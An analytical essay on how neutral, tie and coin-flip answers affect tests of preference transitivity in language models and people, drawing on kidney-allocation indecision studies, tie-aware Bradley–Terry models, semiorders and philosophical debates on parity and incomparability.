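Neither Khan and colleagues nor Mahajan and colleagues measured transitivity. If they had measured it in the formats with a neutral answer, some models would have passed without ranking anything.

The clearest case is GPT-4o, which answered "no preference" for every pair of countries on the five-point scale. The eleven countries form 165 triples. If the researcher records these answers as ties, every triple consists of three ties and is transitive, so the violation rate is 0%. If the answers had been "they cannot be compared", the result would be a partial order with no ranked pairs, which is also transitive. If the researcher discards the answers, no triples remain and the violation rate is undefined.

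A model need not be completely neutral to benefit. Consider an imaginary model that answers "equal" to a fixed share of pairs, chosen at random, and flips a coin for the rest:

| Share of "equal" answers | Triples that violate transitivity | Triples with three strict answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 100% |
| 50% | 59% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 26% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 3% | one in a million |
| 100% | 0% | none |

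When 99% of its answers are "equal", the model satisfies transitivity in 97% of triples, although every strict answer it gives is random. The violation rate rises and then falls as the share of "equal" answers grows, so a model that becomes more willing to say "equal" can look more or less consistent, depending on where it starts. A violation rate of 3% is impressive if the model ranked 95% of pairs, but is almost no evidence of consistency if it ranked 1%, so a transitivity score is hard to interpret without the share of pairs that the model ranked.

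Mahajan and colleagues have published their models' answers, which cover all 560 triples of the 16 values. Another researcher could use them to count the violations, recording "equal" and "depends" separately and reporting the number of decided pairs alongside the count.

### The closest tests of transitivity

No published experiment appears to have posed the same moral comparisons with and without a neutral option and counted transitivity violations in both formats. Studies that count violations tend to leave the option out. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests triples with the question "Which option is morally better?" but tells the model "You must choose one option." *EigenBench* (2025) has models judge which of two responses better fits a set of principles, such as universal kindness. Its data format has a code for ties, but the researchers did not collect ties when they measured cycles.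 Between 3% and 15% of triples formed cycles, depending on the judge and on whether it first wrote an analysis of the responses.

The closest experiment used news summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to judge 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, once with a forced choice and once with "Equal" as a third answer. They also varied whether the article came before or after the summaries.

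They counted cycles in the forced-choice data only among triples where each of the three pairs had the same winner in both orders. Depending on the judge and the layout, between 117 and 365 of the 800 triples qualified, and at most 1.7% of those were cycles. They report the number of qualifying triples next to each rate, and point out that finding no cycles in 117 triples is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%.

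Their other results indicate how many usable triples would remain with a neutral option. When the article came first, GPT-5-mini picked a consistent winner in 72.9% of pairs under forced choice. The r³ formula predicts 310 usable triples at that rate, close to the 315 they found. With "Equal" available, the share of pairs with a consistent winner fell to 48.2%. By the same formula, that would leave about 90 triples, which would make the cycle rate very imprecise.

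Many "Equal" answers were also unstable. Three of the judges used the option, and they answered "Equal" in at least one of the two orders for 1,643 pairs. They answered "Equal" in both orders for only 404 of these, about a quarter. A researcher who asks in one order and records every "Equal" as a tie would therefore record many ties that disappear when the order is swapped. The option was still of some use, since the summaries in the 404 pairs were somewhat more similar to each other than those in pairs where the judge picked a winner both times.

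Adding the option also changed answers that did not use it. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never answered "Equal", yet its share of choices for the first summary rose from 76% to 84% when the article came first. When a judge picked a winner in both formats, it picked a different one 10% to 24% of the time, depending on the judge and layout. For GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, which reason before they answer, much of this was ordinary variation between runs. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, changed 24% of its choices between formats when the summaries came first, but at most 2.6% when Zarei and colleagues repeated an identical prompt.

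This suggests that a neutral option can change firm choices as well as move undecided pairs to the neutral answer. If so, a researcher cannot attribute a lower violation rate to the removal of undecided pairs without checking that the remaining answers stayed the same. The same caution applies to the higher correlations in the study of sixteen values.

Models may also choose a neutral option less often when they reason more. On identical pairs, GPT-OSS-120b answered "Equal" 12.7% of the time with low reasoning effort, 5.8% with medium and 2.3% with high, though Zarei and colleagues ran each setting only once. If the pattern holds for moral questions, models that are neutral when they answer immediately might rank more pairs after reasoning.

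The moral wrongs that Wasson and colleagues used would suit a direct test, because every pair within a block already appears in both orders. DeepSeek V3.2 would be especially informative, because its forced choices usually fit a single ranking, but only weakly. If those choices reflect weak preferences, many should become "equal" once that option is available, and the remaining strict answers should follow the same ranking. If the choices are arbitrary, the remaining strict answers should follow that ranking much less closely.

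## Kidney allocation experiments that test what indecision means

Discarding non-choices and splitting them evenly between the options rest on different guesses about what people would have chosen. A researcher can test both guesses by giving one group a neutral option and forcing another group to choose. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues did this in *Indecision Modeling* (2020) with decisions about who should receive a donated kidney.

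### Two recording rules tested on people

Participants read about two patients who needed the only available kidney. The one who did not receive it would probably die within a year. A short profile gave each patient's age, number of child dependents and daily drinks before diagnosis. On 15 such questions, 62 people could answer "flip a coin" instead of picking a patient, while 60 others had to pick one.

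| | Votes for majority patient | Votes for minority patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin available (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Forced choice (60 people) | 751 | 149 | not offered |

The majority patient is the one who received more votes on a question, and this was the same patient in both groups on all 15 questions. Discarding the coin flips gives the majority patients 581 of 655 votes, or 88.7%. Counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient gives them 718.5 of 930, or 77.3%. The group that had to choose gave the majority patients 83.4% of its votes. McElfresh and colleagues compared both rules for handling coin flips with these forced answers and rejected both (p < 0.01).

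The pooled shares are illustrative and don't estimate the result for any particular question. The groups had different people in them, which could explain part of the gap. The test also treats all votes as independent, although each person cast up to 15, so the p values are probably too small. Discarding coin flips gives more weight to questions on which few people chose to flip, but that had no effect here, because weighting the forced answers the same way leaves their share at 83.4%.

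The totals allow a rough estimate of how the coin flippers would have chosen without the coin. If the coin changed nobody else's answer, about 71% of the 275 coin flips would have to become majority votes for the overall share to reach 83.4%. The coin flippers would then have leaned the same way as the people who chose, but less strongly.

Results differ widely between questions. On one, 35 of the 62 people who had the option of flipping a coin used it, 22 picked the majority patient and 5 picked the other. The majority patient's share is 81% if the coin flips are discarded and 64% if they are split evenly, but 90% of the people who had to choose picked that patient. On another question, nobody with the coin option picked the minority patient, so discarding the coin flips would suggest unanimity, but 9 of the 60 people who had to choose picked that patient.

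The rule for counting coin flips affects a transitivity test only if the test uses the size of the shares. Splitting the coin flips and discarding them both give the same winner as the forced answers on all 15 questions, so neither would change a test that looks only at which option got more votes. Either could change the result of the mixture test, which uses the shares. If P(ab) and P(bc) are both 0.85 for three patients, that test requires P(ac) to be at least 0.70. If a versus c were the question with 35 coin flips, the triple would fail with the coin flips split (64%) but pass with them discarded (81%) or with forced answers (90%).

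Coin flips were also no more common on the questions that divided people most. Across the 15 questions, the correlation between the number of coin flips and the forced group's majority share is almost exactly zero. (The published table gives 2 coin flips for the opening question, but only 26 fits the totals.) Fifteen questions are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and how divided a group is doesn't show how undecided its members are, since everyone might lean slightly towards the same patient and still prefer the coin.

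McElfresh and colleagues describe a choice between two patients who differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other four. People overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when forced to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. This is evidence against predicting forced answers by counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient. But the coin flippers may not have thought the lighter drinker had a better claim. They may have considered one drink too trivial to decide who lives and used it only to break a tie. The hierarchy of countries in GPT-4o's forced choices could likewise reflect either a view that some have a better claim or only a way of breaking ties.

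Interviews suggest that some people reason like this. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 people to explain their kidney choices. Several ignored small differences even in features they considered relevant, and a few wanted to use some features only as tie-breakers. Six were unsure of their judgments, in some cases because they wanted more information about the patients. If one of those six chose to flip a coin, the choice would indicate uncertainty rather than a tie or incomparability.

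### Five explanations of a coin flip

McElfresh and colleagues call the choice of the coin "indecision", and they turned explanations from psychology, philosophy and economics into formulas. Each patient i has a utility u(i), which is a weighted sum of the patient's features. Each response to a pair has a score: S₁ for picking i, S₂ for picking j and S₀ for flipping the coin. The probability of response r is

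pᵣ = exp(Sᵣ) / (exp(S₀) + exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)).

The models differ in how they set the scores. S₂ is always S₁ with the patients swapped, and λ is a threshold that varies from person to person.

| Model | The person tends to flip a coin when | S₁ | S₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | the patients are too similar | u(i) − u(j) | λ |
| Max-δ | the patients are very different | u(i) − u(j) | twice the utility gap, minus λ |
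| Min-U | both patients have low utility | u(i) | λ |
| Max-U | both patients have high utility | u(i) | twice the lower utility, minus λ |
| Dom | neither patient is better on every feature | i's smallest advantage on any feature | λ |

Suppose λ is 1. Under Min-δ, if two patients have equal utilities, each scores 0 and the coin flip scores 1, so the person flips a coin 58% of the time. If the utilities differ by 2, this falls to 27%. Under Max-U, the person flips a coin 58% of the time between two patients who each have a utility of 2, but only 16% of the time between two who each have a utility of 0. Min-δ gives 58% for both of these pairs, because the gap in utility is zero in each.

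The correct way to record a coin flip depends on which explanation is true. Without random error, a person who follows Max-U flips a coin between any two patients above the threshold and otherwise picks the better one. These answers form a weak order with the most deserving patients tied at the top, so recording a tie is accurate. Under Dom with a threshold of zero, the person picks a patient only if that patient is better on every feature, and otherwise flips a coin. These answers form a partial order, and most coin flips express incomparability.

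Max-δ creates a problem for the tie rule. A person might pick a over b and b over c because both gaps are small, but flip a coin between a and c because that gap is larger. Recording the coin flip as a tie produces a mixed violation. Under Min-δ, two gaps that are each too small for the person to decide can add up to one that is large enough, which leads to intransitive indifference.

### From a coin flip to a forced answer

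The same models can describe people who have no coin. In this two-stage account, a person first draws a response from the probabilities above. If the response is a patient, that is the answer. If it is the coin, the person draws again until a patient comes up (with probability q) or picks either patient at random (with probability 1 − q). The probability of a forced choice of i is then

q · p₁/(p₁ + p₂) + (1 − q) · (p₁ + p₀/2).

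(The published formula exchanges q and 1 − q, contrary to the paper's description of the process.)

The fraction multiplied by q is i's share with coin flips discarded, and the expression multiplied by 1 − q is i's share with coin flips split in half. The account therefore matches the first recording rule when q is 1 and the second when q is 0, and forced answers should fall between the two shares. For the pooled votes, q is about 0.54.

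The forced share falls between the two rules on nine of the 15 questions and outside them on six. With about 60 people in each group, chance could explain the exceptions. Or the coin may have changed the answers even of people who did not use it, as a neutral option did for some of the models that judged news summaries.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) provides separate evidence about whether people guess when a forced choice is hard. Participants answered the same kidney questions up to twenty times over two weeks, with no coin option. On three contested questions, people made their own more frequent choice 86% to 88% of the time on average. Someone who chose at random would average about 59% over twenty answers. Most people evidently leaned one way, although the results varied enough that some may have been close to guessing. Answers also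 changed more often on questions that people found difficult.

### Which explanations fit people's answers

For their second study, McElfresh and colleagues recruited new participants and gave each of them 40 randomly generated pairs of patients. After exclusions, each group had 132 people. The researchers also left out 26 people who could choose the coin flip but never did. They fitted every model to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half. For comparison, they included a model that answers at random, a small neural network and a standard logit model, which has no special explanation for indecision.

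| Best-fitting model | People with the coin (106) | People without it (132) |
|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | 29 | 26 |
| Max-δ | 11 | 31 |
| Min-U | 8 | 1 |
| Max-U | 22 | 1 |
| Dom | 0 | 2 |
| Standard logit | 5 | 4 |
| Random answers | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 |

The neural network was the best fit for the most people, but it was unreliable: in the group with the coin, its median score on the test answers was slightly worse than random guessing, probably because it had overfitted to only 20 answers. Among the models that offer an explanation, Min-δ came first and Max-U second. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that similarity explains some people's indecision but not everyone's.

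The margins are small, with median scores corresponding to a probability of about 44% for each test answer under Max-U, 43% under Min-δ and 41% under the standard logit. When the researchers fitted one model to many people's answers at once, Max-U beat Min-δ for a sample of 20 people but lost to it for a sample of 100. With 20 answers to fit and 20 to test, the study gives better evidence that people differ than of why any one person chose to flip a coin.

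Forced answers contain even less information about the reason for indecision. If a person always draws again after drawing the coin, Min-δ and Max-δ both predict that the person picks i with probability σ(2(u(i) − u(j))), although they make opposite assumptions about which pairs cause indecision. Min-U and Max-U both give σ(u(i) − u(j)), a curve half as steep. The study limited the size of the utility weights, so Min-δ and Max-δ may have done best in the forced group partly because they allowed sharper preferences.

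Dom's poor results are not strong evidence against incomparability either. The model requires an advantage on every feature, and about a third of the random pairs had the same number of dependents. Someone could find two patients hard to compare without applying such a strict rule.

### Standard models that give ties a probability

Statisticians had already developed models in which a tie has its own probability. The best known come from Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970), and both extend the Bradley–Terry model. Each item has a positive strength π, and without ties i beats j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, give Davidson's version as

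P(i ≻ j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ)) and P(i ~ j) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ)),

where ν sets how common ties are. In the Rao–Kupper model, P(i ≻ j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + νπⱼ), P(j ≻ i) is the same with the items exchanged, and the remaining probability belongs to a tie.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models. Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge declares a tie when the difference is too small to perceive. Davidson wanted the ratio of wins to losses to remain πᵢ/πⱼ regardless of how many ties there are.

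Suppose i has a strength of 4 and j a strength of 1. If ν is 2 in Davidson's model and 3 in Rao and Kupper's, items of equal strength tie half the time in both.

| Model | i wins | Tie | j wins | i's share, ties discarded | i's share, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 44% | 44% | 11% | 80% | 67% |
| Rao–Kupper | 57% | 35% | 8% | 88% | 75% |

The Bradley–Terry model gives i a share of 80%. Discarding ties recovers this figure exactly if Davidson's model is true. This is because Davidson's model is equivalent to first deciding whether there is a tie and then, if there isn't, choosing by Bradley–Terry, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out. If Rao and Kupper's model is true, discarding ties exaggerates i's advantage. Splitting ties understates i's advantage under both models.

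Splitting can still produce the correct order. According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), if every pair comes up equally often, Davidson's model ranks items in the same order as a score of two points for a win and one for a tie, which is double the score under the half-vote rule.

Min-δ is Davidson's model in different notation, with π = exp(2u) and ν = exp(λ). A researcher who fits Davidson's model to moral comparisons therefore assumes that people are undecided because the options are close. In the kidney study, that explanation best fit 29 of the 106 people who used the coin.

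Data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies, also cast doubt on the link between ties and closeness. Ameli and colleagues found that both models had errors above 10% on ties with a single ν for all pairs, and that letting ν vary between pairs greatly improved the fit. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that ties were hardly more common between chatbots with similar ratings. Very easy questions produced more ties, presumably because both chatbots answered them well. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings slightly improved predictions, including predictions of ties.

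Neither model can test transitivity by itself. Both assign every item a single strength, so the fitted strengths always form a transitive ranking, even if the answers contain cycles. To test it, a researcher would have to check how well the model fits or count the violations in the original answers.

### Language models with a coin

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 14 scenarios from the kidney pilot to nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered the whole series 60 times, with its earlier answers still in view. In one version, the options were "Choose Patient A", "Flip a coin" and "Choose Patient B".

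The models rarely chose to flip a coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, but still much less than people, who chose it in 30% of their answers in the pilot. The researchers then replaced "Flip a coin" with four other options, one at a time: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The wording had some effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare.

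None of the five options clearly expresses a tie or incomparability. Someone can think that both patients deserve the kidney and still rank one above the other. A coin flip is a way to allocate the kidney, and a person might choose it because it seems fair or because they do not want to be responsible for the decision.

How rarely the models are indecisive also depends on the task. GPT-4o rarely flipped a coin between patients, but it always chose "no preference" between lives in different countries when that option was available. Comparisons of chatbot replies, like the kidney scenarios, seem to produce few ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions.

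A model can avoid the coin without having a stable preference. Gemini 1.5 Pro never chose the coin at either the lowest or the highest temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). But in the forced version, reversing the order in which the patients were described changed its preferred patient in three of the 14 scenarios. The same reversal changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference in five scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in none.

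Seeing their earlier answers may have discouraged some models from using the coin. When Dickerson and colleagues asked each question separately, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped a coin in two scenarios where the patients differed only in how much they drank. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 always did so in one. Coin use increased only slightly overall, but a difference in drinking also led most people to prefer the coin in the example from McElfresh and colleagues.

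Raising the temperature had a larger effect. At the highest setting, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose the coin flip. But they also often produced gibberish, and the researchers resampled until they got a clear decision, so these coin flips are poor evidence that the choice was difficult for either model.

### Training models on human indecision

Dickerson and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) four open models, ranging in size from Gemma 3 4B to Gemma 3 27B, using answers from the 132 people who had the coin option in the second kidney study. They trained the models on each person's first 30 answers and tested them on the last 10. None of the models flipped a coin before fine-tuning, but afterwards they did so in a substantial share of their answers. The most accurate model, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 66% of people's responses, up from 45%.

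The models often flipped a coin on different questions than people did. More than 60% of the models' coin flips were on questions where the person had picked a patient, and on more than 75% of the questions where the person had flipped a coin, the models did not. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models learned to express indecision but not when it was appropriate.

These percentages are less damning than they look, because the models were given only the patients' profiles and nothing about who was deciding. Suppose people flip a coin on 30% of questions, as in the pilot, and nothing about the patients predicts when. Even if a model matched this rate perfectly, 70% of its coin flips would fall on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and it would miss 70% of the person's own coin flips. Researchers could separate this unavoidable error from bad calibration using the pilot's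 questions, since about 60 people answered each one, but not using the second study, where each person answered a different set of pairs.

Much of the indecision seems to depend on the person. Of the 132 people, 26 never used the coin. Dickerson and colleagues found that a small neural network trained on everyone's answers predicted 67% of the test responses, while separate networks, each trained on 20 answers from one person, predicted 76% of that person's remaining answers.

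## Whether ties and incomparability judgments are consistent across three items

Choosing to flip a coin between two patients can mean different things for different people, and one such answer seldom shows which meaning applies. Judgments about three items can rule out some meanings, because each is consistent with only some patterns of answers.

### Which patterns each meaning allows

Let A ? B mean that the model has considered both wrongs but does not choose between them, whether it answers "equal", "I can't decide" or "they cannot be compared". The answer may mean that the wrongs are exactly equal, differ by too little to notice, or are incomparable.

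Consistent answers form a weak order if every non-choice means exact equality, and a partial order if every non-choice means incomparability. If a non-choice instead means that the difference is too small to notice, they form a *semiorder*, which the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced in 1956. Every item has a score, and the judge ranks A above B only if A's score is higher by more than a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 1 and scores of 1.6, 0.8 and 0 for A, B and C, the judge cannot separate A from B or B from C, but ranks A above C.

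| Judgments | Exactly equal | Too close to notice | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ≻ C | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| A ≻ B, A ≻ C, B ? C | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| A ≻ C, B ≻ C, A ? B | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| A ? B, B ? C, A ? C | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| A ? B, B ? C, A ≻ C | violation | allowed | allowed |
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ? C | violation | violation | violation |
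| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A | violation | violation | violation |

Suppose a judge doesn't choose between A and B, or between B and C, but ranks A above C (A ? B, B ? C, A ≻ C). If the researcher records the non-choices as ties, this pattern is intransitive indifference. It contradicts exact equality, but it is consistent with a judge who states a preference only when the difference between two items exceeds a threshold. It is also consistent with a partial order.

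The mixed violation, A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ? C, contradicts all three meanings of a non-choice. In a weak order, A and C cannot be equal if B lies strictly between them. In a semiorder, A exceeds C by more than two thresholds, so the difference must be detectable. In a partial order, strict preference is transitive, so A ≻ C must hold. The contradiction remains even if some non-choices are ties and others are incomparabilities, because the two strict judgments still require A ≻ C. A researcher can therefore show that these answers are inconsistent without knowing what the non-choice means.

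This does not apply to refusals, which leave a judgment missing rather than contradicting the other two. Random slips can also create mixed violations. If a model ranks A, B and C correctly but randomly gives a non-choice on 5% of all pairs, about 4.5% of its triples will be mixed violations. Caution may create them too. Suppose a judge answers only when at least 90% sure, and is 90% sure of both A ≻ B and B ≻ C. Its confidence in A ≻ C may be as low as 80%, in which case it declines to answer even though its beliefs are coherent.

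The chance level also depends on which meaning is chosen. Exact equality rules out 14 of the 27 possible patterns, so random answers violate it in 52% of triples. The other two meanings each rule out only eight patterns, which lowers the rate to 30%.

Three items cannot separate closeness from incomparability, since the last two columns of the table are identical, but four items can. Suppose a model ranks a serious lie (a) as worse than a small one (b), and a severe act of cruelty (c) as worse than a mild one (d), but is undecided between either lie and either act of cruelty. These answers form a partial order but not a semiorder. With a threshold of 1, the two strict judgments require (a − b) + (c − d) to be more than 2, while the non-choices between a and d and between c and b require (a − d) + (c − b), which is the same sum, to be at most 2. If the researcher records the non-choices as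 ties, this pattern is Kułakowski's worst case, with as much inconsistency as possible, but it is fully consistent if they are recorded as incomparability.

### The small-improvement test

Philosophers construct the pattern A ? B, B ? C, A ≻ C to argue that two options are not exactly equal. They start with two options that seem neither better nor worse than each other, improve one slightly, and compare the improved version with the other option. In a "which is worse?" task, the equivalent is to make one wrong slightly worse.

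Let A be breaking a promise to drive a friend to the airport, and let B be reading a stranger's letters. A+ is the same broken promise, except that the friend also has to pay €10 for a taxi. Suppose a model is undecided between A and B, says that A+ is worse than A, and is still undecided between A+ and B. If A were exactly as bad as B, anything worse than A would also be worse than B. So either the model's indecision between A and B did not express a tie, or its answers are inconsistent.

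According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at this kind of argument for preferences in 1954, and Luce presented a version in 1958 he credited to Howard Raiffa. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* applies the test to Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and caring for his mother. If a slightly larger contribution to the war effort would not settle the matter for him, he did not regard the options as equal.

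One small increase in the friend's loss rules out that the two wrongs are equally bad, but not that they are close. The researcher can keep raising the loss, to €100, €1,000 and €10,000. If the model calls the broken promise worse once the loss reaches €50, the original wrongs may have been close. If it is still undecided at €10,000, closeness is a poor explanation, because breaking the promise would have to be nearly as bad as reading the letters at both the original loss and €10,000.

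Suppose a model ranks A++ above A+ and A+ above A, but is undecided between B and each of the three. A strict semiorder, in which the model is undecided only when two acts differ by no more than a fixed threshold, rules this out, because A++ and A would differ by more than two thresholds while each lay within one threshold of B. But the threshold may depend on which acts are compared. An extra €10 is easy to notice when two acts are otherwise identical, and harder to notice when one is a broken promise and the other an invasion of privacy. Indecision that persists across a wide range of harm sizes is therefore better evidence of incomparability than indecision that persists across many tiny steps.

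GPT-4o's choices between a car and a sum of money vary the sum in steps too large for a small-improvement test. Its answers at $3,000 and $10,000 give the triple $10,000 ≻ $3,000, $10,000 ≻ car and $3,000 ? car. Every meaning in the table allows this triple and the one with $1,000. One step more than tripled the $3,000 and the other removed two thirds of it, so neither rules out exact equality.

### What the test shows

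Philosophers disagree about what follows when a small improvement leaves a choice undecided. If "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two options can compare, this result seems to show that the options are incomparable. Derek Parfit and Ruth Chang deny that this list is complete.

In Parfit's example, a novelist and a poet compete for a literary prize, and neither is worse than the other. A second poet is slightly better than the first but need not be better than the novelist. Parfit concludes that the first poet and the novelist may be "roughly equal" and holds that this imprecision would remain even if we knew all the facts.

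In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that such options are "on a par" rather than incomparable. Her *chaining argument* starts with Mozart and a sculptor so much less creative that the two are easy to compare. It then considers a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. Chang holds that a small difference in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart.

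Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. Elson thinks "is comparable with" is vague in the same way, and that Chang's defense of its precision fails.

The dispute between Chang and Elson has little effect on how a researcher counts violations, because parity and incomparability both fall under A ∥ B. Neither is transitive, so both allow intransitive indifference. Testing a model on a series of ever worse broken promises would not settle the dispute. Suppose the model says that reading letters is worse than breaking a promise by arriving a minute late, but is undecided when the broken promise is serious. Its answer has to change somewhere along the series, and Chang and Elson would both expect that change.

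On the vagueness view, one of the three ordinary relations holds, but it is indeterminate which. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the test cannot distinguish such indeterminacy from incomparability. John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness rules out incomparability. His argument relies on a *collapsing principle*: if it is false that B is worse than A, and not false that A is worse than B, then A is worse than B.

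Suppose the broken promise gets gradually worse, and over some range it is incomparable with reading the letters. Just beyond that range there should be borderline cases, in which it is false that the letters are worse and unclear whether the promise is. The principle implies that the promise is definitely worse in each of these cases. The range of incomparability would then need a sharp edge, which is implausible for a word like "worse". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the principle and holds that they weaken Broome's argument. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also questions whether vagueness excludes incommensurability, and presents a formal model that allows both.

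Silk argues in *Comparative Vagueness* that "more" can be vague because it is unclear how much of a property makes a difference, and uses a semiorder to represent this vagueness. A threshold may therefore be part of what the comparative word means, rather than a result of the judge's limited perception.

Another possibility is that one wrong is worse but the judge does not know which. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue for a principle that supports this kind of explanation. For every comparative, if two things are each at least as F as themselves, then one of them is at least as F as the other. Applied to "bad", this means that of any two wrongs, one is at least as bad as the other. If they are right, "neither is worse and they are not equal" is never true, and a model that gives this answer is mistaken, uncertain or dealing with a vague case.

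Counting triples cannot distinguish vagueness, uncertainty and incomparability, because all three can produce the same answers. Suppose a judge has several acceptable ways of weighing wrongs and ranks one wrong above another only if all of them agree. One way gives reading the letters a score of 1 and another gives it 3, while both give the broken promise 2 and the version with the taxi fare 2.1. Both rank the taxi version above the plain one but disagree about how either compares with reading the letters, which produces a small-improvement pattern. Mixed violations cannot occur in this model, because if every way of weighing ranks A above B and B above C, every one also ranks A above C. The different scores could represent vague boundaries, gaps in the judge's knowledge or values with no common scale.

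### Triples measured on texts

The most detailed published counts come from language models that judge texts. The judgments are not moral ones, but the counts show how much measured consistency depends on what a tie means.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small models compare pairs of texts from two collections of 200. The models chose which school reading passage students would find easier to understand, or which student essay was better. They saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if a model changed its answer. The researchers then counted cycles, mixed violations and intransitive indifference separately. The table gives five of their twelve results.

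| Judge and texts | Same winner in both orders | Cycles | Mixed violations | Intransitive indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, passages | 80% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B, passages | 22% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, essays | 79% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 10.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B, essays | 83% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, essays | 34% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 29.3% |

Across all twelve results, the cycle rate was 0.0%, mixed violations ranged from 0% to 4.9% of triples, and intransitive indifference ranged from 3.6% to 29.3%. Gemma-3-4B violates transitivity in more than a quarter of its triples if ties mean exact equality, but in none if they mean only that the model could not separate the texts. Under the second reading, GPT-5.4-nano's rate on the essays falls from 15.6% to 4.9%.

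The paper does not state how many triples it checked, but every percentage it published for the passages matches a whole number of triples out of 243, and every percentage for the essays matches a whole number out of 225. If those were the totals, the true rate of cycles could still be slightly over 1%, even though the paper found none.

The low rate of mixed violations still shows that the strict answers follow an order much more closely than random answers would, even for a judge that changes its answer on most pairs. If Gemma-3-4B had placed its ties on random passages and chosen winners at random for the rest, 5.7% of its triples would have been mixed violations. The same calculation for GPT-5.4-nano on the essays gives 20%, but the observed rate was 4.9%.

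Brocai and Becker argue that intransitive indifference can be legitimate, because A and C may be far enough apart to rank even if B is too close to both. Their data support this explanation over incomparability. GPT-5.4-mini chose the same passage in both orders for 66% of the pairs that teachers had rated closest in readability and 96% of those rated furthest apart. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if the texts were incomparable. But readability is close to a single scale, so one would expect little incomparability anyway. It may be more common between moral wrongs of different kinds, such as a broken promise and an invasion of privacy.

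The ties may also come from position bias rather than from judges finding the texts equal. Suppose a judge scores every text consistently but adds a fixed bonus to whichever comes first. It picks the same text in both orders only if the scores differ by more than the bonus. Recording every other pair as a tie produces a semiorder with the bonus as its threshold. The judge is never indifferent, but its data can contain a lot of intransitive indifference, with no cycles or mixed violations. Gemma-3-4B fits this description well, because whenever its answer changed with the order, it had picked the first text both times. When Ministral-3-14B's answer changed with the order on the essays, it had nearly always picked the second text.

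A violation count of this kind is also a weak guide to the quality of the ranking. Gemma-3-4B's ranking of the passages correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which had far fewer violations. Across the twelve results, the share of stable answers on the pairs furthest apart predicted accuracy reliably (correlation 0.90), but the total violation rate did not (correlation −0.61, not significant after correction).

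Wang and colleagues divide violations differently in TrustJudge. They call a triple "circular" if A ≻ B and B ≻ C but the judge does not rank A above C. This category includes mixed violations as well as true cycles, so treating the circular rate as a cycle rate will overestimate the number of cycles. Their "inequality" category is intransitive indifference.

Brocai and Becker credit TrustJudge with the finding that ties cause 85% to 90% of transitivity violations. The text of TrustJudge does not give this figure, but it says that most inconsistencies originate from tie judgments. The percentage may come from a chart it refers to, which divides the errors into circular and inequality violations. If 85% to 90% is the share of inequality violations, the share that involves a tie is even higher, because some circular violations also contain a tie. In Brocai and Becker's data, every violation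 involves a tie because there were no cycles.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence against the idea that many ties arise because a text is better in one respect and worse in another. With Llama-3.1-70B as judge, 7.2% of sets of four texts contained a violation when the question was about overall quality. In another experiment, the model judged factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately, and the average rate was 44.7%. Trade-offs between these qualities cannot explain violations that occur when the judge considers one quality at a time. The two experiments used different texts, though, so the change of question may not have caused the increase.

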